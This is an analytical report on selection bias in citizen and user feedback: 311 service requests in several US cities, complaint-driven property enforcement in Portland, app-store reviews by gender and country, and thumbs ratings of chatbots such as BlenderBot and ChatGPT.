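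Whether to adjust for the type of request depends on the question. Someone who suspects dispatchers of favoring rich callers should compare requests of the same type. The unadjusted average is more relevant to how long residents live with their problems, because a long wait for a sidewalk is still long even if people across town would have waited just as long for one.

Other research broadly supports the view that the type of request matters. In *Examination of Social Disparities/Inequalities in Utilization and Quality of 311 Services*, Shi, Yuan and Guo (2025) found that income, the share of Black residents and other traits predicted response times in one southeastern US city in 2016. After they adjusted for the type of request, only the share of Hispanic residents and the age of the housing still predicted them.

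An average over many types can also hide differences that cancel out. In an earlier analysis of 6 million requests, Hamel and Holliday found that Los Angeles removed graffiti faster in wealthy neighborhoods but dealt with dead animals and streetlight complaints faster in less affluent ones, according to Governing's *Is 311 Fair?*

The Philadelphia Citizen has reported a much wider gap in Philadelphia, one of the 13 cities. Nick Jain, a local businessman and blogger, analyzed about 466,000 requests from 2024 and 2025 and found that the median lower-income ZIP code waited 54% longer than the median higher-income one. Jain also argues that "closed" means different things in different neighborhoods. If so, comparisons of closing dates are less informative, because a city can close a request quickly without fixing anything. The Calgary students avoided this problem by going back to see whether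 the problems they reported had been fixed.

### Where the delay builds up

All these comparisons start the clock when a request arrives. Residents start waiting when the problem occurs, and Liu and colleagues tried to measure this longer wait for New York's most dangerous trees. They divided it into three stages:

- **Reporting:** from the damage to the first report, which the researchers estimated from duplicate reports.
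- **Inspection:** from the first report to the first inspection, according to city records.
- **Work:** from the first inspection to the completed work order, also according to city records.

For trees in the highest risk group, the median total delay was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. Inspection and work each took less than a day in Manhattan. In every other borough, a typical dangerous tree took longer to be reported than one in Manhattan took to be reported, inspected and dealt with. If every borough had the citywide delay, Manhattan's trees would wait about twice as long as they do now, and those in Queens about 40% as long.

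Slow reporting is not the only cause of delays in city services. People in the Bronx report damaged trees quickly for a borough outside Manhattan, at a rate about 20% higher than in Queens and 40% higher than in Brooklyn. But the city is slow to deal with the most dangerous trees there after it learns of them. Public records of tree requests at all risk levels also show a long wait for inspection in the Bronx.

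| Borough | Requests | Share inspected | Median wait for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 33,659 | 54% | 2.8 days |
| Staten Island | 69,436 | 51% | 5.2 days |
| Queens | 235,363 | 65% | 6.0 days |
| Bronx | 54,839 | 70% | 7.9 days |
| Brooklyn | 176,030 | 67% | 8.2 days |

The Bronx has the highest share of requests inspected but nearly the longest wait. Demand alone does not explain this, since the Bronx has less than a quarter as many requests as Queens. In Brooklyn, inspection and work on the most dangerous trees take about a day each, much less than the waits in the table, so a borough can have long waits across all requests without having long waits for urgent ones.

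Liu and colleagues calculate that if inspection and work each took one day in Queens, the Bronx and Staten Island, total delays there would fall to about Brooklyn's level. Every borough other than Manhattan would also need faster reporting to match Manhattan's delays.

That last conclusion is the least secure because it depends on the assumption that many incidents can never attract a second report. Without that assumption, the reporting gap between Manhattan and Queens would nearly vanish, Manhattan's total would be far longer than 2 days, and almost all of the difference between the two boroughs would come from inspection and work. The figures for delays in those two stages come from city records and do not depend on the assumption, but they leave out trees that the city never inspected or never finished work on. In every borough, the city eventually completed work on more than 89% of the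 high-risk trees it inspected.

### Boston's sidewalks, reported or not

Boston's public works department scored the condition of every sidewalk from 0 to 100 in 2012 and again in 2015, so improvements could be measured even on streets that nobody had complained about. *Where the Sidewalk Ends* (de Benedictis-Kessner, 2023) matches these scores with the 311 requests made in between to study the effects of reporting on sidewalk conditions.

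Sidewalk scores rose by an average of 1.6 points in neighborhoods with an above-median share of white residents and fell by 0.9 points in the others. This difference remained after adjusting for the sidewalks' condition in 2012, but a smaller difference between richer and poorer neighborhoods did not. Residents of whiter and richer neighborhoods also requested sidewalk repairs more often.

Requests only partly explained which sidewalks improved. Sidewalks in whiter neighborhoods tended to improve whether or not anyone made a request, while those in less white neighborhoods improved as much only on streets with at least three requests.

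City workers' own choices may contribute to the difference between neighborhoods. While out on a job, they sometimes notice other faults, fix them and log them in the 311 system. Whiter neighborhoods averaged 19 such records for sidewalks, compared with 16 elsewhere. This could reflect favoritism, but some of the difference may come from unequal reporting, because workers have more chances to notice faults where residents' requests bring them more often.

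These are correlations, unlike the Calgary results. A badly broken sidewalk attracts more requests and also has more room to improve, which could make requests look more effective than they are. The average gap between neighborhoods is real, but race and the number of requests together explain less than 1% of the variation in how streets changed, so most of what happened to any particular sidewalk had other causes.

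### When the complaint is about a neighbor

A neighborhood that complains a lot tends to benefit when the complaints are about trees and sidewalks, but it can be harmed when cities rely on complaints to enforce rules about private property, because each complaint brings an inspector to someone else's home. Vocal users then burden other people instead of only getting services for themselves.

Portland, Oregon, enforces its rules on overgrown lawns, peeling paint and similar conditions almost entirely through confidential complaints from neighbors and passersby. An inspector who finds a violation also cites any others in view, and the owner has 15 or 30 days to correct them. If the owner doesn't, the city issues fines and places a lien on the property, which lets it collect the money when the home is sold. *City's reliance on complaints for property maintenance enforcement* (2021), from the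 Portland Ombudsman's Office, gives the example of a loose gutter, which would cost the owner $299 a month for three months and $598 a month after that, or $6,279 over a year before fees and interest. A blind 79-year-old veteran accrued more than $88,000 in liens after neighbors complained about tall grass, a boat and vehicles on the property.

The office analyzed 15,227 complaints about owner-occupied homes from 2013 through 2018 and compared complaint rates with 59 neighborhood traits. Complaints were most common where more people of color lived and where home prices had risen fastest over five years. They were less common where more residents had advanced degrees. City inspectors told the office that newcomers to a neighborhood tend to complain about long-term residents, which fits the link with rising prices.

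The office also found that inspectors neither worsened nor reduced the imbalance, so neighborhoods with more complaints had correspondingly more violations and liens. Inspectors found more than 30% of complaints to be without merit each year, but dismissing those complaints cannot correct for the homes nobody complained about. If a hundred homes have fences that are too high and neighbors report only three, all three complaints are valid and the other 97 owners pay nothing.

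Portland's figures do not show that neighbors complain more readily about homes in diverse areas, because no one inspected a random sample of homes to measure how common violations are. Poorer owners may defer more repairs, which would produce more valid complaints even if neighbors everywhere were equally likely to report a violation. Either way, the fines fall heavily on people who may not be able to afford the repair.

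According to a later review by the Portland Ombudsman's Office, *Ombudsman's review finds City has partly implemented recommendations*, the city has given low priority since 2022 to owner-occupied homes with fewer than six non-critical housing violations, and it can waive fees for low-income owners. The policy on non-critical violations does not cover nuisance cases such as trash and tall grass, which make up about half the caseload. Liens on owner-occupied homes totaled nearly $11 million in June 2023, about the same as in 2021, and were larger and more numerous in ZIP codes with cheaper homes.

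In February 2024, a Vietnamese restaurant in Portland shut down after one person complained repeatedly about odors and the city took enforcement action. The city has since changed its rules, and it now investigates an odor only if at least five people living within 150 feet complain within 30 days. This stops one persistent complainant from starting a case alone, but it also stops a single household with a genuine problem that its neighbors do not notice or report.

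### Predicting need from reports

Cities can also use past reports to predict where problems will occur and send inspectors before anyone calls. In Washington, DC, rat inspectors mostly went where residents had reported rats, so Casey, Wilson and Yokum (2018), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Smell a Rat?*, built a model from the city's 311 data to help find unreported infestations. The Lab @ DC, the city government's research team, says the model predicted rats well in test data but less accurately when inspectors went out to check. This is probably because test data from past inspections overrepresent the places where people complain, so a model can do well on them and still fail on blocks where nobody calls.

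A model trained on reports learns to predict reports, which can differ from predicting need. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*. They combined 9.6 million New York reports about 139 types of problem with about 1 million city inspections covering five of those types, including streets, parks and rats. The inspections had to be independent of complaints, so for rats they kept only those that looked like scheduled block-by-block checks, with many buildings in the same area inspected in one week.

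Their model is a graph neural network, which represents neighborhoods as a network and lets adjacent ones inform each other's predictions. It predicts the condition of each neighborhood and, separately, the chance that someone files a report there in a given week:

P(report) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αr + θ·X)))

Here r is the inspection rating, X stands for neighborhood traits such as income and age, and α and θ measure how strongly reports depend on each. The model can use rated neighborhoods to learn how reporting differs between neighborhoods in the same condition. It then applies what it has learned to neighborhoods without a rating.

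The researchers trained each model on 18 months of data and tested it on the following six months. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions matched reality perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated to it.

| Training data | Correlation with inspection ratings | Correlation with reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Reports and inspections | 0.53 | 0.24 |

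The model trained only on reports was much better at predicting future reports but almost useless for predicting the conditions that inspectors found. A city that chose a model by how well it predicted 311 calls would wrongly choose this one.

Most of the improvement comes from the inspections themselves. Adding reports helped mainly when inspections were scarce and reports were a reasonable guide to conditions, as they were for rats. Inspectors rate only five of the 139 types of problem. For the rest, the model assumes that people report them, on average, in the same way as those five. The researchers found that this worked in data they had partly simulated to fit the model's assumptions, but they could not check it against real conditions because the other types have no ratings.

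Among neighborhoods in similar condition according to the inspections, those that were denser, richer, whiter, older or more educated reported more.

A model can account for unequal reporting even without inspection data, but it is then hard to tell whether the resulting decisions are fairer. Agostini and colleagues used their flood model to decide where New York should send inspectors after a storm. Letting reporting rates differ between neighborhoods, instead of assuming a single rate, made the recommended inspections match the makeup of the city's population more closely. This allocation is fair only if floods affect all groups about equally, which the researchers could not check.

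Fairness rules can have the same bias. Aldridge and colleagues trained models to triage complaints to New York's buildings department using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions earn the highest reward. They included a reward for treating neighborhoods equally, which they estimate slowed the process by only 4% to 7%. But this reward measures cases escalated per complaint. In the two districts from the start of this report, residents report 60 of A's 100 potholes and 40 of B's 200. If the city acts on half the reports in each district, it satisfies the rule but deals with 30% of the potholes in A and 10% of those in B.

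Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use census data on language and education to adjust roughly for it. They recommend correcting complaint counts for differences in reporting before setting the reward. They also found that repeated complaints predicted real violations better than the raw number of complaints did. Repeated complaints are therefore useful for triage, but they also depend on who is willing to call again.

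## Who writes app-store reviews, and which ones developers act on

Researchers who study 311 can compare requests with street scores, inspections and census data, but app reviews come with much less information. A review on Google Play shows a name, a date and a star rating, but not the writer's age, income or gender, or anything about users who didn't leave a review. Researchers have therefore either asked users about their habits or guessed who wrote each review from the username and the country of the store.

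### Who gives feedback, and where

Tizard, Rietz and colleagues, in *Voice of the Users*, surveyed 1,040 software users in December 2019 about written feedback in app stores, on product forums and on social media. About 31% had written feedback in at least one of these places, and more than three-quarters of those people had used only one. Because the survey included people who never write reviews, it shows what share of users do, which can't be calculated from a collection of reviews alone.

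| Group | App stores | Product forums | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 18% | 13% | 7% |
| Men | 20% | 18% | 8% |
| Women | 15% | 8% | 6% |
| Under 18 | 7% | 0% | 5% |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 34% | 28% | 26% |
| Has worked in software | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Has not worked in software | 16% | 12% | 6% |

The gap between men and women was statistically significant for app stores and forums but not for social media. The high rates for people aged 35 to 44 come from only 50 respondents. People who have worked in software write more feedback on every channel, so developers hear disproportionately from users like themselves.

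Men's lead over women also appears to be larger for feature requests than for bug reports. Among people who had written app-store reviews, 48% of women and 41% of men had reported a bug. Multiplying these shares by the share of each group who write reviews gives about 7% of all the women surveyed and 8% of all the men. The same calculation for feature requests gives about 3% of women and 5% of men. These figures are rough because only 66 of the women had written an app-store review.

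People use app stores and forums for different reasons. On app stores, 65% of reviewers wanted to show appreciation, 52% to influence improvements and 35% to show dissatisfaction. On forums, 70% wanted help. A developer who reads only the app store will therefore see more praise and fewer accounts of where users get stuck.

Star ratings and written reviews also come from partly different people. About 52% of respondents had given an app a star rating, and two-thirds of these had done so only when prompted. Just 18% had written a review, and two-thirds of these had written at least one without a prompt. An app's average rating thus includes many people who would not have rated it without a prompt, while its written reviews come from a smaller and more motivated group. Twenty respondents volunteered that they had given feedback to make the prompts stop.

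In November 2020, Tizard and colleagues asked 936 people why they had stayed silent when an app disappointed them. For app stores, about 78% agreed with each of three reasons: they would look for an existing answer online, they would look for another app, or a resolution would take too long. Hirschman called the second response exit. Almost half had not known that a review could influence the app, including 55% of women and 41% of men. Women were also somewhat more likely to find app stores confusing.

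Neither sample represents software users in general. Tizard and colleagues recruited heavily from a pool of volunteers at a German university and, for the second survey, from student forums at a Chinese one. Students made up 62% of the first sample and 80% of the second. Participants also chose to answer questions about giving feedback, so the surveys may overrepresent people who like to give it.

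### Guessing gender from names

Studies of actual reviews don't rely on people's memories, but they have to infer who the reviewers are. *Gender and user feedback* (Guzman and Paredes Rojas, 2019) examined 919 reviews from eight countries, all with usernames identified by hand as male or female. Men wrote 57% of them, according to Tizard and colleagues. The share ranged from 83% in India to 33% in Australia, but these national figures are imprecise because there were only about 115 reviews per country on average.

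*A Study of Gender in User Reviews on the Google Play Store* (Noei and Lyons) used two software tools to predict reviewers' gender from their names. It collected 739,598 reviews of 156 popular apps in Canada from the first half of 2019 and kept the 438,707 on which both tools agreed. *Gendered Stylistic Variation in Brazilian Portuguese Google Play Reviews* (de Melo, 2026) started with 76.7 million reviews of 96 apps and compared reviewers' first names with Brazil's 2010 census. It labelled a name only if at least 95% of the people who had it were of the same sex.

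| Study | Labeled reviews | Share by men | Average stars, men | Average stars, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman and Paredes Rojas | 919 | 57% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Noei and Lyons | 438,707 | 67% | 3.70 | 3.94 |
| de Melo | 22.3 million | 58% | 4.21 | 4.32 |

These methods discard many reviews. Noei and Lyons could not label 41% of theirs, and de Melo could not label 71%, mostly because the username was missing or not in the census data. If women had written three-quarters of the reviews that Noei and Lyons could not label, men and women would have written equal numbers overall. That is unlikely, but some women may choose neutral names online to hide their gender, which would make the tools undercount them.

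Some of the gender labels are also wrong. Noei and Lyons tested their method on 383 names that three people had classified by hand, and 94% of its labels matched. This measures agreement with those three people's guesses, since none of the reviewers had stated their gender. De Melo did not test a sample of labels. Random mistakes tend to make two groups look more alike, so the real difference in ratings may be slightly larger than the measured one.

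Even if every reviewer's gender were labeled correctly, the review counts would not show that women are less willing to write reviews. As with 311 requests, the counts also depend on how many people have something to report. In Noei and Lyons's data, a calendar app about babies' development received nearly eight reviews from women for every one from a man, while a video player received 47 from men and two from women. Women wrote more reviews than men for 39 of the 156 apps. Nobody outside the stores knows how many men and women use each app, so some of the two-to-one ratio may reflect which apps were in the sample. Tizard and colleagues' survey is better evidence of a difference in willingness, although many of its respondents were students.

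### Happier women, or quieter unhappy ones?

The two largest studies found that women give apps higher ratings than men do. Women might like the apps more, or dissatisfied women might be less likely to say so. In *Gender rating gap in online reviews*, Bayerl, Dover and colleagues found a similar gap in 1.2 billion observations from five review platforms. They also ran two lab studies, each with more than 1,100 people, to investigate the cause. They argue that men and women generally have similar opinions but differ in which ones they post.

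*Behind-the-Paper* reports that satisfied men and women were about equally likely to post a review, but dissatisfied women were less likely to post one than dissatisfied men. The evidence suggests that women expect more backlash for being negative, which the researchers consider only one possible reason for the difference.

This kind of silence can make women's reviews fewer and more positive. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women use an app, and 300 of each dislike it. Reviews come from 2% of the satisfied users, 4% of the dissatisfied men, and 2% of the dissatisfied women.

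| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 14 | 12 | 46% |
| Women | 14 | 6 | 30% |

A developer would conclude that the app works better for women, although exactly as many women as men dislike it. This is the *missing not at random* problem described earlier. Bayerl and colleagues' lab participants were Americans fluent in English, so the explanation may not apply to Brazilian app users. If it does, it would explain the higher ratings there without any difference in how well the apps work.

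### Reviews from different countries

Researchers can identify a reviewer's country more reliably than their gender, because Apple runs separate stores for different countries. Explaining why reviews differ between countries is harder. In *Does Culture Matter?*, Fischer, Walczuch and Guzman (2021) collected 647,141 App Store reviews of 15 apps from eight countries and analyzed a sample of 390 from each country. They grouped the countries by psychologist Geert Hofstede's scores for individualism and uncertainty avoidance, which is roughly a society's desire to know what will happen.

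Reviews from more individualist countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, were longer and had lower ratings. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 stars, which is small compared with the variation within each group. Reviews from countries with high uncertainty avoidance were shorter, but their ratings were not significantly different.

These results are stronger evidence that the eight countries differ than that individualism is the reason. Each group has only four countries, which also differ in language, income and the alternatives available to users. The statistical test treats the 3,120 reviews as independent, so it overstates the certainty of a link with culture when only eight countries are compared. Hofstede's scores also come from surveys of employees at a single company. The sample has the same number of reviews from every country, so it does not show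 which countries' users review most.

Fischer, Tabbassum and Guzmán (2024), in *Do User Backgrounds Matter?*, analyzed 2,911 tweets and App Store reviews and found that the difference between what men and women wrote about depended on where they lived. In the tweets, women submitted more bug reports than men. A correction based on the average woman and the average country could therefore be wrong for women in a particular country.

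### Why ratings pile up at the extremes

Online ratings often form a J shape, with many five-star ratings, a smaller group of one-star ratings and few in between. Two selection steps can produce this pattern even if most people would find the product mediocre. First, people who expect to like a product are more likely to get it. Second, among those who get it, people with strong opinions are more likely to write a review.

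The following example starts with 10,000 people who might try an app, grouped by the rating each would give it after using it.

| Rating they would give | People | Share who get the app | Users | Share of users who review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 2 stars | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 3 stars | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 | 0.25% | 4 |
| 4 stars | 2,000 | 80% | 1,600 | 0.5% | 8 |
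| 5 stars | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 4% | 36 |

The average opinion is 3.0 stars among all 10,000 people, 3.6 among users and 3.9 among reviewers. People with one-star or five-star opinions make up 23% of users but write 74% of the reviews. Users with three-star opinions are a third of the total and write 6% of the reviews.

The first step matters mainly to developers who want new users. They need to know what put people off downloading the app, and reviews come almost entirely from people who did download it. A developer deciding what to fix for existing users can reasonably ignore people who never wanted the app. The first step probably filters out fewer people when an app is free, since they can download it on a whim and be disappointed. The second step affects both kinds of developer because it leaves out ordinary users who find the app acceptable but slow.

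*The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, 2020) provides the broadest evidence for the second step, using more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most platforms had a high proportion of extreme ratings, but the proportion varied with how selectively customers posted reviews. Experiments and surveys confirmed that people with extreme opinions were more likely to post, and that this makes reviews less informative. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) found that asking customers directly for a review can reduce the bias toward extreme ratings.

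Besides selection, changes in rating standards and in people's experiences can make ratings more extreme. In *Shifting Standards or Changing Preferences?*, Fang, Sun and Wu used language models to compare the text of nearly seven million Yelp reviews, mostly of local businesses, with their star ratings. They attribute 65% of the growth in five-star reviews to people giving more stars for the same experience, and 80% of the growth in one-star reviews to worse experiences. If app users have changed in the same way, a rise in one-star reviews is better evidence of a change in the app than a rise in five-star reviews.

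### From a review to a repair

The busiest app in Noei and Lyons's sample received 17,840 reviews from Canada's store alone in just over six months, or about 90 a day. Development teams can use software to filter reviews, sort them by topic and rank them before anyone decides what to answer or fix. Each step can add to the existing imbalance in who writes reviews.

Many reviews contain nothing a developer can act on. Fischer and colleagues (2021) found that 26% of the reviews they sampled reported a bug, 22% requested a feature and 5% asked for support. The rest were mostly general praise or complaints. Tizard and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Pagano and Maalej that about a third of reviews were useful. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people now use the App Store more often to report problems, but the difference could also come from the choice of apps and countries.

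Some filters treat longer reviews as more informative. Such a filter would keep more reviews from countries where people write at length, even if users elsewhere reported the same faults in fewer words.

Researchers have used English-language reviews, often from the United States, to develop many of the tools that sort reviews into bug reports, feature requests and other topics. Fischer and colleagues argue that these tools may work less well where people write about different things or express satisfaction differently. This is plausible, but their study measured differences between reviews and did not test whether any tool made more mistakes on reviews from particular countries.

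If a team starts with the most common topic, a group that writes more reviews has more influence. In Noei and Lyons's data, 26% of men's reviews and 20% of women's concerned devices and connectivity, while 23% of men's and 28% of women's concerned learning. If every labeled review counts equally, learning leads by less than one percentage point. If men and women have equal weight, it leads by 2.5 points. Learning ranks higher than devices and connectivity either way, but a larger difference in what the groups wanted could reverse the order.

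These figures combine reviews of 156 apps, so they partly reflect the different apps that men and women use. Developers would have to repeat the calculation for their own app to see whether their priorities would change.

**Ranking by stars.** Other tools put reviews with low ratings first because those users are presumably the least satisfied. Apple also recommends this to developers who cannot answer everyone. It brings serious faults forward, but it also favors people who give low ratings freely. In de Melo's data, men wrote 58% of the labeled reviews but 64% of the one-star reviews. Fischer and colleagues warn of the same problem between countries, since a crash reported in a three-star review from a country with generous reviewers would rank below a similar crash in a one-star review from elsewhere.

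Developers had publicly replied to about 13% of the reviews that Noei and Lyons labeled. Reviews with a reply had about 0.85 fewer stars than reviews without one of similar length, sentiment, popularity and rank. This fits earlier research they cite, which found that developers tend to deal with low ratings first.

A reply to a review doesn't reliably show whether the developer fixed the problem. A company can thank a reviewer and leave the bug in place, or fix it without answering anyone. Developers also learn of faults from crash logs and support messages, so a repair that follows a complaint may not be a response to it. Noei and Lyons counted replies but did not trace complaints to changes in the code, so their results cannot show how often a review leads to a repair. Only a third of the people in Tizard and colleagues' first survey thought their reviews would probably or definitely change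 an app.

### Do women's complaints get less attention?

Guzman and Paredes Rojas saw little risk that software for processing reviews would disadvantage women. In their sample, men's and women's reviews were similar in sentiment, content, rating, timing and length. They reasoned that an algorithm using only these features would treat both groups alike, but cautioned that they needed a larger sample to generalize.

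Noei and Lyons found that women in their sample wrote fewer reviews and gave higher ratings than men, and that developers replied to 10% of women's reviews, compared with 14% of men's. They concluded that apps will come to fit men's needs more closely, and that women may review even less as a result.

Part of the disagreement comes from sample size. Guzman and Paredes Rojas studied 919 reviews. If the ratings in their sample varied as much as those in Fischer and colleagues' App Store sample, a test would miss a real gap of 0.24 stars, the size Noei and Lyons found, about 40% of the time. It would miss a gap of 0.1 stars, the size de Melo found, about 85% of the time. The smaller study found no significant difference, but this does not contradict the larger ones.

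The two studies also concern different sources of bias. Guzman and Paredes Rojas asked whether software would treat women's reviews differently from men's. Even if software treated every review the same, ranking complaints by volume would give more weight to the group that wrote more of them. The study's data contained more reviews by men, so its reassuring result about sorting reviews does not extend to counting them.

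Noei and Lyons found that developers replied to 13.7% of men's reviews and 10.2% of women's. This gap is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it first appears, because Noei and Lyons did not compare men's and women's reviews with the same number of stars. About 49% of women's ratings were five stars, against 39% of men's. If developers never replied to five-star reviews and replied to all others at the same rate regardless of gender, a 10.2% reply rate for women would imply a 12.2% rate for men. In this example, the difference in stars accounts for more than half of the gap. It would account for more if developers concentrated on one-star reviews and men gave one star more often than women did, and for less if developers also replied to many five-star reviews.

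The choice of app could explain some of the remainder. If developers of communication apps reply more often than developers of puzzle games, men will receive more replies because they write a larger share of the reviews of communication apps. Hamel and Holliday found a similar pattern in city services, where neighborhoods waited different lengths of time largely because they requested different jobs. To test for unequal treatment, researchers would need to compare men's and women's reviews of the same app with the same rating and a similar complaint.

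A developer who treats identical reviews the same way can still disadvantage women. Noei and Lyons's topic analysis classed 21% of women's reviews and 22% of men's as bug reports, so women mentioned faults almost as often despite giving higher ratings. If a woman gives an app four stars and mentions that it loses her messages, a team that starts with one-star reviews may never reach her complaint. Sorting reviews by type of problem before looking at the stars would avoid this, but it would not recover complaints that dissatisfied women never posted.

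Other users, by contrast, seem to notice women's reviews more than men's. Women's reviews received an average of 11.1 likes, compared with 8.8 for men's, and appeared more often among the ten reviews that Google Play ranked highest for each app. Women's reviews may therefore have more influence on people choosing an app than on its developers.

### What a summary leaves out

App stores now also offer AI-written summaries of reviews. A short summary has room for only a few themes, so the rule for choosing them matters, much as it does in ranking. Suppose an app has 10,000 recent reviews, of which 2,000 complain about the price, 1,500 about advertisements and 100 about buttons that a screen reader cannot identify. A summary of the most frequent complaints would mention the first two. The third appears in only 1% of reviews, but it may mean that blind users cannot use the app.

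Reviews that a summary omits usually remain on the store's page, so the harm depends on how people use the summary. A shopper who reads only the summary might buy an app that does not work with a screen reader. A developer who uses the summary to plan repairs could overlook the fault for months, even though searching the full set of reviews for accessibility problems would turn up a hundred reports of it.

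A summary can also make a skewed set of reviews look like a consensus. In the earlier example of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 18 of the 46 reviews are negative. A summary could accurately report that most reviewers like the app, but readers couldn't tell from it that dissatisfied women had posted half as often as dissatisfied men. To judge whether a summary represents minority complaints fairly, a store would have to compare it with the full set of reviews, and compare those reviews with the opinions of users who didn't post any.

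## Who rates chatbot answers

AI companies run chatbot conversations on their own systems, so they know much more about users who never rate an answer than app developers know about users who never leave a review. They could compare users who rate answers with those who don't, but they have published little about this. The public evidence comes from a few company studies, a 2023 survey, some interviews, and collections of conversations that users agreed to share.

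### Ways to judge an answer

In May 2023, ChatGPT users could give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then comment. If they asked for a second answer, they could say whether it was better, worse or the same. By May 2024, ChatGPT could also ask users to choose between two side-by-side answers, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024).

| Channel | What it records | What it leaves out |
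|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Approval or disapproval of one answer | The reason, unless the user adds one |
| Hearts on Meta AI | Warm approval | Dissatisfaction |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user prefers | Whether either answer was good |
| Comparison with a second answer | Whether the new answer was an improvement | Users who never asked for a second answer |
| Written comment | What the user liked or disliked | Users who won't take the time to write |
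| Correction in conversation | What was wrong, and often what the user wanted | Users who give up or leave |

The company decides when to show users two answers side by side and ask which they prefer, while users have to start most other kinds of feedback themselves. Like prompts to rate an app, these questions probably bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. Some people may choose at random just to get back to their conversation.

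ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it, so someone who praised an answer and later learned it was false could not withdraw the praise.

Thumbs ratings can also be a poor measure of overall quality. Meta released its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to adults in the United States in August 2022, and users who gave a thumbs-down could pick a reason from a menu. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues analyzed about 227,000 conversations and paid crowdworkers to judge samples of the bot's messages.

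| User's reaction | Messages | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

About 48% of the reactions were positive, which on its own would suggest that about half of the bot's messages were bad. Crowdworkers approved of about 83% of the messages that got no reaction. Weighting their verdicts by the counts in the table suggests that they would have approved of about 68% of the messages that got a reaction.

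The gap between 83% and 68% arises because users reacted more often to bad messages. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this effect, and here it occurs in a real chatbot. The remaining gap, between 68% and 48%, arises because users judged the messages more harshly than the crowdworkers did. The users may have been right, since they knew what they had wanted from the bot.

### How many users leave ratings

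About 31% of BlenderBot's users rated at least one message, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. People who visit an experimental chatbot may be unusually willing to comment on it, so both shares could be lower for a chatbot that people use for everyday work.

Ratings were much rarer on an AI coding assistant that Google built for its own developers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of use by a sample of 372 of these developers. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 people, or a third of the sample, rated anything. The number could be much lower, because one person may have rated answers in many conversations.

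Heavy users have more influence even if everyone is equally willing to rate. If users rate 0.6% of answers, someone who has received 10 answers has about a 6% chance of having rated at least one, and someone who has received 500 has a 95% chance. A company that counts each rating equally therefore hears mostly about its heaviest users' experiences.

### The 2023 survey of ChatGPT users

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 to learn who gives feedback and why. Men made up 63% of respondents, and more than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34. About a fifth worked, or had worked, in a field related to AI or data science.

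| Channel | Respondents who had used it | Share of those who gave feedback at least about half the times they used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | 76% | 53% |
| Comparison with a second answer | 63% | 47% |
| Written comment | 29% | 26% |

Daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings. The link was weak, and daily users also see more answers, so it does not show that they are more willing to rate any particular one. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to have written comments. The researchers found few differences between demographic groups in the kinds of feedback they gave, although written comments varied by region.

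People who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives, although OpenAI had asked for feedback about harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT. Only 11% of commenters had received any follow-up from the company.

The sample does not represent ChatGPT users, or even those who give feedback. The researchers recruited through their own social media accounts, forums for AI enthusiasts and developers, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. On Prolific, they chose whom to invite after asking people whether they had submitted chatbot feedback. This helps explain why 84% of respondents had used at least one of the three channels. Respondents reported their behavior from memory. More than half of those who gave thumbs ratings said they did so about half the times they used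 ChatGPT or more often, while Google's developers left ratings in 2% of their conversations.

The survey cannot show that men are more likely than women to rate answers, because most ChatGPT users at the time were probably men. OpenAI estimated that as many as 80% of users were male in the first weeks after the 2022 release, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). Among users whose names OpenAI could classify in January 2024, 37% had typically feminine names and 63% had typically masculine names, according to its report *How people are using ChatGPT*. The share of men in the survey, eight months earlier, was also 63%.

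The survey is now mainly of historical interest. The share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names reached 52% by July 2025, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found faster growth in lower-income countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, whereas the survey's Prolific participants all had to be fluent in English. The skew toward younger people has partly persisted. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent the largest share of messages in the first quarter of 2026, although older users were gaining.

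### What companies do not publish

No comparable data exist on who rates ChatGPT's answers today. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, breaks down usage by age, type of first name, region, topic and work use, but not by whether people rate answers.

OpenAI analyzes ratings internally. Messages asking for information or advice score higher on direct user feedback, according to a passage from Chatterji and colleagues' paper quoted in National Review. The company can therefore link ratings to types of conversation.

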